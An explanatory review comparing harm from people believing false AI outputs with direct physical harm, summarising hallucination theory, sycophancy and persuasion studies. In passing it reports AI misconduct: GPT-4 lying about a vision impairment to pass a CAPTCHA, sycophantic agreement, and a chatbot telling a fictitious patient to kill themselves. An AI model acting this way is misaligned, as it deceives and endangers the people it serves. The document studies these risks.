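# Harm from believing false AI outputs, compared with physical harm from AI systems

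## What does it mean for a machine to cause harm by being believed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can hurt people through their actions or their statements. A driverless car can injure a pedestrian by braking too late, and a chatbot can cause physical harm through its answers. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented example in which a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and asks whether their health is at risk. The chatbot replies that they are probably just hungover. These are symptoms of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst, and they require emergency treatment. Unlike the car, which can injure people whatever they believe, the chatbot causes harm here only if the user believes its answer and stays at home.

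A false output is a statement by a machine that is untrue or seriously misleading, whether or not anyone intended it to be. Harm through belief results when someone acts, or fails to act, because they believed a false output. Direct physical harm is injury or damage that a machine's actions cause without depending on what anyone believes. Most of the false outputs researchers study come from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn from text and answer in ordinary language. A wrong match from a face-recognition program can also mislead people.

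The words "seriously misleading" are included because true statements can create false beliefs. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish fabrication (inventing content) from omission and "pragmatic distortion" (true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis). They surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to score models. All 50 tested fabrication, nine tested omission and three touched on pragmatic distortion. A reply that lists a drug's benefits but omits a dangerous interaction would pass most of these tests.

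### The chain from output to harm

Harm through belief needs a sequence of events. A machine produces a false output, a person comes across it and believes it, the belief enters into a decision, the person acts on the decision (or does nothing when they should have acted), and damage follows. Each event presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(false output) × P(exposure | false output) × P(belief | exposure) × P(decision | belief) × P(act | decision) × P(damage | act)

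If any factor is close to zero, the harm almost never happens. If the chatbot had told the user to call an ambulance, there would have been no false output to believe.

Exposure to a message is easy to overlook because experimenters supply it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides political persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. In its survey experiments, with 10,417 participants, chatbots persuaded about as well as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. But propagandists have to pay to get voters to that point, and the researchers judged that conventional campaigning was still much easier to scale. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own headache has already sought out its answer, so the need for exposure protects people far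 less against bad advice than against propaganda.

Doubt can prevent this kind of harm by keeping people from believing a false output. Weidinger and colleagues exclude nonsensical outputs from their account because they are unlikely to produce false beliefs. Warnings can also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them cut the average shift in their attitudes from about 13 points to 6.3. About half the effect remained, though, and when a false output is an honest mistake, there is no persuasive intent to disclose.

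Changes in belief and changes in action also do not always go together. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge people to sign real petitions, and in one of their two experiments this raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Yet the chatbots that most changed people's opinion of a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Much of the extra signing came from people who already supported the cause. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's advantage over human persuaders in changing attitudes extended to raising real donations, where it competed with professional fundraisers. The two findings are compatible, because AI can do better than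 people at changing both attitudes and actions even if the best method for one is not the best for the other. Both studies also concern actions that people had to be persuaded to take, whereas the user with the aneurysm only has to stay in bed to be harmed, and a false reassurance is enough to keep them there.

Finally, whether believing the machine leads to harm depends on circumstances. Someone told that their headache is only a hangover may really have a hangover, or a friend may call an ambulance anyway, and such near misses leave no record.

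In the car's case, an error can cause injury without anyone believing an output. The software uses sensor data to control the brakes, and the impact follows an error within seconds. A slower speed or an alert safety driver can still prevent the impact, but the pedestrian has no claim to doubt and no time to get a second opinion, and usually never chose to deal with the car. Belief can play a part earlier, since a driver may look away from the road because they think the car can drive itself. That belief is about the car's ability, and the driver holds it before the error occurs.

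### Route and kind

"Through belief" and "direct" describe how harm is caused, not what the harm is. Material harm, meaning damage to body, property, money or liberty, can be caused either way.

| Kind of harm | Through belief | By a machine's direct action |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | A user accepts that aneurysm symptoms are a hangover and stays at home | A car brakes too late and hits a pedestrian |
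| Loss of money or property | A user follows false legal advice and has to pay a fine | A delivery robot runs into a parked car |

The upper left cell includes a real case, in which doctors treated a man for bromide poisoning after he consulted ChatGPT about replacing table salt. Chatbots differ from "physically dangerous" AI in how they cause harm, but the resulting harm can also be physical.

Medical regulators make the same distinction. European guidance on in-vitro diagnostics, the tests that laboratories run on blood and other samples, is quoted by Casus Consulting as covering harm that is "not physically and directly caused" by the test but follows from a medical decision. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that under this guidance most of the harm is expected to be indirect, because the tests work on a specimen and not on the patient's body. RAPS also reports that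 Britain's medicines regulator takes a similar view of medical software and gives misdiagnosis as its example. The European Union's AI Act has a definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), that includes any malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Some harm involves neither physical injury nor anyone believing a false output, as when a program deletes a company's records. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible borderline case, in which several financial systems react alike to the same misread input and set off a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices. An error leads to a loss, as it does when a person believes a false output, but here the error passes from program to program and no person is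 in a position to doubt it.

### Where false outputs come from

Shi and colleagues imagine an LLM telling a user that a supplement "has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety" when it has none. The model could produce this same sentence for different reasons. It may have lacked the information and filled the gap with something plausible, or it may have gone along with what the user already seemed to think. Or the false claim may have served an objective, such as keeping the user engaged.

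Filling the gap is hallucination: a fluent false output that a model produces without having been told to deceive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their explanation starts from a simpler task, that of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one checks whether the probability it assigns to a statement exceeds a threshold. They proved that

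error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot sort true ones from false ones unless it has seen them, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong.

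That result applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know". But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger theorem, by Xu and colleagues, that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The theorem gives no error rate for the questions people actually ask, and that rate may be very low.

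Agreement with a user's mistaken idea goes by the name of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analysed what it does to someone who reasons perfectly well. Let d₀ be the evidence the user already has, and h* the hypothesis they put to the chatbot. An impartial source would reply with fresh evidence from the world. A sycophantic one replies with evidence, d₁, that fits h*. Averaged over the hypotheses a user might have started with and the replies each would bring, the probability of any hypothesis h is the same after the exchange as before:

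E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Users as a group learn nothing from the conversation, but each user grows more confident in their own guess because they keep receiving examples that fit it. This happens even if their only mistake is assuming that the source is impartial.

Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment with 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 from further examples that a chatbot gave them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of those who saw random even sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot. The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. More people dropped out of the random condition, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. In another condition, the researchers told the chatbot to give examples that confirmed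 each user's guess but still fit the rule, and only 8.4% found the rule. Every example in that condition was supposed to be true, so the selection of true examples can be enough to mislead people.

The remaining source of false outputs is instruction, as when someone asks for a fake news story or a letter from an invented relative in trouble and the model writes it. Weidinger and colleagues call a falsehood disinformation if it is intended to mislead and misinformation if it is not. The intent normally belongs to the person giving the instruction. Shi and colleagues also allow that a model may mislead in pursuit of its own objective, but they require evidence that it has the objective, represents the deception as serving it, and selects the output for that reason. One of their examples is GPT-4's false claim to have a vision impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines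 out. *HACK* (2025) notes a related distinction between a dishonest answer, which conflicts with the model's internal "beliefs", and one that is merely untrue.

The right remedy depends a good deal on why an output is false, even though the cause makes no difference to the person who is misled. Better training signals can reduce a model's guessing and flattery, but they do little to stop a fraudster who wants the false text.

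### Trust, reliance and persuasion

Trust is the attitude that a source is probably right, while reliance is acting on what the source says. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude that may lead to reliance and reliance as behaviour that an observer can measure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on machines they do not much trust, to save time or reduce their workload. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

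Overreliance means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also use the word for handing over a task that one should have kept, as when a programmer accepts code with a security hole despite knowing enough to catch it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that overreliance can stem from user error or from a wish to avoid responsibility. Overreliance may therefore not always involve belief, since a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen may hold no belief about the case. Incident reports seldom reveal whether the person believed the output.

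Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. Moving from 50% to 99% accuracy cuts the error rate fiftyfold, so total harm rises only if the number of answers people act on, multiplied by the stakes of each, grows more than fiftyfold. The accuracy figures alone don't show that this would happen. But it could, because many people would ask a reliable chatbot about questions as serious as chest pain, which they would not ask one that is wrong half the time.

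Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes someone to hold a false belief. Shi and colleagues use a broader definition, under which any output that systematically produces false beliefs is deceptive, whether or not it does so deliberately, so hallucination counts as deception. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing harms because it distinguishes accidental falsehoods from lies.

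El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm that can occur when a machine influences someone. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's reasoning or autonomy. Outcome harm is any bad result of the person's decision. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone persuaded by good arguments to cook a child a nutritious meal may not know about the child's allergy. Manipulation does process harm even if the victim benefits from the decision. It is unclear whether hallucination counts as manipulation. The 2024 definition of manipulative output mentions misrepresenting information and does not require intent, so some hallucinations might qualify. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as deliberate, which would exclude hallucinations.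 On that reading, a hallucinated drug dose does no process harm, though the outcome harm may be lethal.

Researchers cannot ethically let participants come to real harm, so Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used changes in belief and small commitments of money as stand-ins for outcome harm in their experiments. Controlled experiments can test whether AI outputs change what people believe and do, but evidence that those changes lead to real harm has to come from documented cases or from allegations that no court has yet tested.

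### Where risk taxonomies put this harm

Weidinger and colleagues included this kind of harm in an early catalogue of 21 AI risks, writing that poor or false predictions "can indirectly cause material harm". They point out that this can happen even when the subject isn't sensitive. For example, a driver abroad might cause a crash after getting the wrong traffic rules from a chatbot. They labelled the risk "observed", but their example was a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early LLM, whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. It answered "I think you should". Nobody acted on the answer, so only the output had been observed, not harm from someone believing it.

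*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is now the largest catalogue, with 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Its category 3.1, "False or misleading information", covers AI systems that inadvertently spread incorrect information, and notes that people who make decisions based on false beliefs can suffer physical, emotional or material harm. ("Material" excludes bodily harm here, since "physical" is listed separately.) The category covers only accidents. Disinformation campaigns belong to 4.1, fraud and targeted manipulation to 4.3, and overreliance to 5.1. A poisoning caused by bad advice could fit under 3.1 or 5.1, and under 4.3 if a swindler had commissioned the advice. The late-braking car would probably go under 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", which also includes failures that injure nobody.

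A second scheme in the repository sorts risks by cause: whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the result was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. It does not separate harm through belief from physical harm. Harm through belief requires both a machine's error and a person's decision, so it doesn't fit neatly under either "human" or "AI". A residual class covers interactions between the two and unclear cases, and holds about a fifth of the risks. Slattery and colleagues concede that the division simplifies. The entries are also risks described in documents rather than injuries that happened, so counting them cannot show which kind of harm does more damage.

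## How often do people follow machine answers that are wrong?

Nobody records how often people accept false answers in ordinary chatbot use, so researchers who want to measure this have to control the answers themselves. Two teams did so in 2026, one with puzzles and the other with film trivia. Both found that people gave fewer correct answers when they had a chatbot that gave wrong answers than when they had no chatbot.

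### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test and had them type in their own answers. The test uses short puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

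Their first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 worked alone, and 238 could choose to consult a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) on the screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short, confident explanation. It worked normally on any other subject.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. The last two averages include people who never asked it anything.

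People opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer. When they did, they gave that wrong answer 79.8% of the time, compared with 92.7% for following the chatbot when it was right. In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw said that the figure of about 80% comes from this first experiment and applies only where people used the chat. Including the puzzles on which they didn't open the chat, people adopted the chatbot's error about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

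Across all their experiments, Shaw and Nave report that people followed wrong answers at a lower rate, 73.2%. This figure again covers only cases in which someone opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, but it includes people who were working against a clock or earning money for right answers. In another 19.7% of those cases, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

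Adopting a wrong answer lowers accuracy only if the person would otherwise have been right. The chatbot gave the same tempting wrong answers that people often give unaided, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. People adopted the chatbot's error on 42% of the puzzles and accuracy fell by 14 points, so on balance about one adopted error in three replaced a right answer. Among people who opened the chat, the loss was roughly 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), assuming that having a chatbot on screen made no difference to those who ignored it. That assumption seems fair, because in the second experiment people who opened the chat once or never scored about as well as people without a chatbot.

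The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

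Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a machine's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. However, the experiments recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so someone who got a puzzle wrong on their own, then opened the chat and found that the chatbot agreed, would count as having surrendered.

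### Time pressure, pay and feedback

A second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the unaided comparison. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% but barely changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). It also made recovering from a bad answer harder. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's error and found the right answer in only 6.2% of cases. They followed right advice no more often than wrong advice (67.4% compared with 72.3%), so there is no sign that they could tell the two apart.

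In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants 20 cents for each right answer, with entry into a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, but they still accepted more than half of it. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious.

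Pay and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles when they had no chatbot. Unaided accuracy was 64.2% in the group with pay and feedback and 42.4% in the group without. With wrong advice, the two groups scored 45.5% and 30.7%, which are drops of about 19 and 12 points. The difference between the drops may be noise, because each person answered only one puzzle unaided. But there is no evidence here that pay and feedback reduced the damage from a wrong answer, as opposed to raising everyone's score. Because the same people got both, the experiment can't show how much either would do alone.

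### Giving up "I don't know"

People who doubt a machine's answer can decline to answer at all, which is often the safest choice in real decisions. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether a chatbot makes people less willing to do this. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

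The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained on text would probably have to make them up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. For example, a character called Monica in *Like a Cat on a Highway* drives a Toyota Aygo, but the model answered that she drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and that the car reflects her practical nature.

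In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the chatbot and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The live chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time people declined 44% of the time without the chatbot's answers and 3% with them, the largest drop in the series. In the later experiments, people in some groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the fourth and fifth experiments (numbered 3 and 4 by the researchers), a reminder of this rule appeared with every question, and in the last one the chatbot's answer appeared automatically.

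| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without chatbot | "I don't know" with chatbot | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, advice on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, advice on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
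| 4, advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Where no money was at stake, pooled accuracy fell from 27.5% without the chatbot to 9.2% with it. People with the chatbot attempted more questions but got fewer right, so it must have led them to wrong answers on some questions they would have got right on their own. This loss of correct answers matters more than the drop in "I don't know" answers, since guessing carried no penalty in those groups and people had little reason not to guess.

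Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in Experiment 2. With no money at stake, people without the chatbot had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With the chatbot, average confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10%. When money was at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without the chatbot and 73.5 with it.

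Under the payment rule, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above one half. Someone who is 73.5% sure should therefore answer, and people with the chatbot did. Based on the averages in the table, they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without one. Their decisions fitted their beliefs, but those beliefs were badly wrong, so this experiment comes closer than the puzzles do to showing harm through belief, on a very small scale.

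Money changed behaviour somewhat. In Experiment 3, people consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when they could lose money and 5.3 when they couldn't. Having money at stake also raised the accuracy of people with the chatbot from 11% to 16%. People declined to answer a little more often when they could lose money. This increase was similar with or without the chatbot, although the researchers had predicted that it would be smaller with the chatbot. But people with the chatbot and money at stake declined far less often than people with neither.

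### What people say they trust

People sound more guarded in surveys. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults, each asked about two of six topics. The share who trusted information from LLMs at least somewhat was 38% for personal relationships, 63% for elections, 67% for health, 69% for legal matters, 70% for climate change and 71% for public services. On every topic except personal relationships, between 16% and 24% trusted it "very much". On most topics people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than LLMs, though on climate change they trusted LLMs more than friends. They trusted newspapers, television and social media less than LLMs on every topic.

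People who trust a chatbot only "somewhat" can still follow most of its wrong answers. The survey asked people to rate a chatbot alongside an expert, but participants in the experiments had no expert to consult, so they only had to trust the chatbot more than their own guess. Enock and Margetts similarly note that in everyday life people may choose a convenient source they trust well enough over a better one that is harder to reach. The high ranking of online search is also less reassuring because search engines now include AI-written summaries in their results.

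In the puzzle experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, a one standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. The survey found that people who used LLMs at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic. The survey can't show whether use builds trust or trust leads to use, but either way, frequent users are probably among the people most likely to accept an error.

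But people can rate an adviser highly and still not follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, after discussing it with ChatGPT, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ significantly. They were about £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no discussion. This may be partly because the chatbot and the human advisers recommended nearly the same amounts, about £37 and £36 when they named one. A donation also has no right answer, and what people planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave after it. The chatbot had much more room to influence people in the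 puzzle and film experiments, because those participants were looking for a fact they knew they might not have.

In older research on advice from computers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. These findings are compatible, because aversion set in after people had seen an error. Most participants in the 2026 experiments never learned of the chatbot's errors. When Shaw and Nave told participants after each puzzle whether they had been right, participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, likewise found that when a chatbot was always wrong, people came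 to rely on it less only if they learned the right answers.

The results are more surprising when compared with how people treat human advice. According to a review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate. This reluctance protects them from bad advice, but it was largely missing when a chatbot gave advice about film trivia.

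### When following is the sensible choice

A person can reasonably follow an answer that turns out to be wrong. Suppose someone can't tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. If they think it is right with probability p, and would themselves be right with probability q, they should follow it whenever p is greater than q. They will then adopt all of its errors but still be right more often than if they had ignored it. By this argument, a high rate of following wrong answers may result from using a good tool rather than from carelessness.

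Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from their business school, adds that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. Nave agreed in an interview that surrendering to a correct AI makes sense (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”*, 2026). He was concerned that people whose chatbot was wrong ended up worse off, and more confident, than people without one.

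The paper's data support the objection more strongly than the paper acknowledges. The chatbot was right only about half the time, far less often than a current chatbot would be on such puzzles, yet access to it still raised average accuracy in four of the five conditions.

| Condition in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot, right and wrong answers combined |
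|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 46% | 51% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64% | 63% |

The first experiment also gives a rough break-even point. Right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong ones lowered it by 14.3. If r is the share of its answers that are right, then

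average change in accuracy = 25.2r − 14.3(1 − r)

which is positive when r is above about 0.36. If people used it in the same way, a chatbot that was wrong on six puzzles out of ten would still have helped them slightly.

But people had a better option than following the chatbot blindly, because the tempting answers to these puzzles are easy to check, as Shaw told The Capitol Forum. A person who tested the chatbot's answers with a little arithmetic could have kept most of the gain from the right ones and avoided most of the loss from the wrong ones. The paid group partly achieved this, following 92% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. People without pay or feedback followed 88% and 80%, which suggests that many of them weren't checking. Whether that was unreasonable depends on how much effort a right answer was worth to them, and the unpaid groups earned no money for right answers.

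Averages also give every error the same weight. A chatbot could improve someone's accuracy overall while adding errors in the few cases where errors are dangerous. Neither set of experiments varied how much harm an error would do, apart from the few cents at stake.

Marcoccia and colleagues say their design rules out the objection that participants were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the chatbot was almost always wrong. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person had reason to expect, and the participants had no way of finding out that this chatbot was so poor. Many had probably used others that were usually right. The researchers tried the same six questions on three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about Monica's car, but they were often right on the rest. Expecting a chatbot to know these films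 would therefore have been too optimistic for Step 3.5 Flash but much more accurate for the three newer models.

The effect of putting money at risk is better evidence against the objection. The chatbot's recorded answers were equally bad whether or not people could lose money, yet people who could lose it asked for those answers less often and scored higher with the chatbot available. Some of the people with nothing at risk must therefore have had doubts or knowledge that they didn't use, which fits carelessness better than a considered judgement that the chatbot was reliable. But the gain was only five to seven points, so this accounts for a small part of the errors. For the rest, the question is whether an ordinary user should know that a chatbot is less reliable on an obscure visual detail than on a famous fact, when it answers both in the same confident tone.

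### Samples, stakes and the choice of questions

The type of participant probably matters least. Marcoccia and colleagues recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the basic payment was 30 pence. People who want to finish quickly might accept any answer on the screen. Shaw and Nave's results partly reduce this concern. People in their first experiment, which took place in a laboratory, followed wrong answers 79.8% of the time, and the unpaid Prolific group in their third experiment did so 80.0% of the time. The UK survey matched the population by age, gender and region, but 93% of its respondents had used an LLM, compared with 58% in another UK study in 2026. Since regular users are more trusting, the survey probably overstates how much the public trusts LLMs.

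The low stakes are a stronger objection. The most anyone could earn from one answer was 20 cents and a lottery ticket. Both teams found that even small sums made people more careful, so larger ones might do more, and somebody worried about their health might check a second source. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked anything up. Participants may also have assumed that researchers who built a chatbot into a survey were vouching for it. Shaw told Dolan that the puzzle experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon", not a full account of everyday use, and that he and Nave planned to study medical, legal and educational settings next.

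The main limitation of these results is the choice of questions. Shaw and Nave picked puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and had the chatbot give that answer. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that hardly anyone remembers. In both cases the false output was plausible and hard for the person to spot, so the rates apply to errors of that kind. An absurd answer, or a mistake about something the user knows well, would presumably fool fewer people.

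Harm also depends on how often the machine is wrong, because these rates cover only wrong answers. If a chatbot were wrong on 2% of questions and people used it as they did in the first puzzle experiment, they would adopt its error on about 0.8% of all questions (0.02 × 0.528 × 0.798). The last two factors would be higher if, as Weidinger and colleagues suggest, people rely more on a model that is nearly always right. Shaw and Nave set their chatbot to be right about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues set theirs to be almost always wrong, so neither team tested how people treat the rare mistakes of a chatbot that is usually right.

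## What helps people notice a wrong answer, and what hides it?

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments, which included a chatbot that gave several right answers and then a wrong one. Learning the right answers made people warier of a chatbot that was always wrong, but it also made the first mistake of a previously accurate chatbot more persuasive.

### Learning from an adviser's record

Each participant answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in every answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered each one again. The adviser was usually an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it argued against the participant's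 first answer. Only some participants saw the right answer after each conversation.

The third experiment left out the adviser that was right half the time. The fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on it. Among people who had received feedback, 67% gave in to an adviser that had been right four times, and 21% gave in to one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That last difference could easily be chance, but people without feedback showed no sign of having become warier of the adviser that had been wrong every time.

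Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but made them more likely to accept the helpful adviser's first false claim, which 67% accepted with feedback and 38% without. Weidinger and colleagues saw this danger in accurate models.

People were much easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant was unsure about. With feedback, 95% switched to the answer of an adviser that had always been right, 80% to that of one that had been right half the time, and 61% to that of one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. People this unsure might switch about 40% of the time by chance, but 61% is still well above that after four exposed mistakes. In a survey after the last conversation, the group that had seen these four mistakes rated their chance of following the adviser in real life at only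 2.5 out of 7. They also thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them.

Simply stating a wrong answer persuaded far fewer people than conversation did. In the third experiment, half the participants saw only a one-line message naming an answer, with no reasons. On the fifth question, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

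The fourth experiment compared an LLM (GPT-5) with human advisers, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across the five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65%, including conversations that began in agreement. On the fifth question, having a perfect record rather than a half-right one made a large difference for the LLM (90% against 55%) but little for human advisers (51% against 45%).

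The human advisers were ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a doctor or a lawyer. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM. One such statement was that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The LLM's messages were also about four times as long. Nobody told the people receiving advice what kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the LLM recognised it as a machine, so its success did not depend on passing for a person.

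### Flattery, effort and confidence

Jones and colleagues had another LLM label the content of 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against those of human readers. The odds of persuasion were about 1.5 times as high when the adviser flattered the participant. They were 2.5 times as high when the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message and allowed for what the participant had written first, which makes it less likely that the chatbot was just flattering people who were already starting to agree. An experiment that varied flattery at random would show whether it causes the effect. Appeals to authority were more common in conversations where persuasion failed.

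People who scored higher on "need for cognition", a questionnaire that measures how much someone likes effortful thinking, were slightly harder to persuade, by about four percentage points per standard deviation. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on questions from those fields, even though their initial answers were more accurate.

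People who were confident in a right answer were somewhat harder to mislead. Using pooled data from all four experiments, the researchers estimated that an LLM arguing for a falsehood would persuade 82% of people who were 50% sure of the right answer and 60% of those who were 90% sure. Confidence mattered less among people who started with a wrong answer (83% and 77%). But people can't tell which of their confident answers are right. On these questions, which the researchers had chosen to be tricky, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

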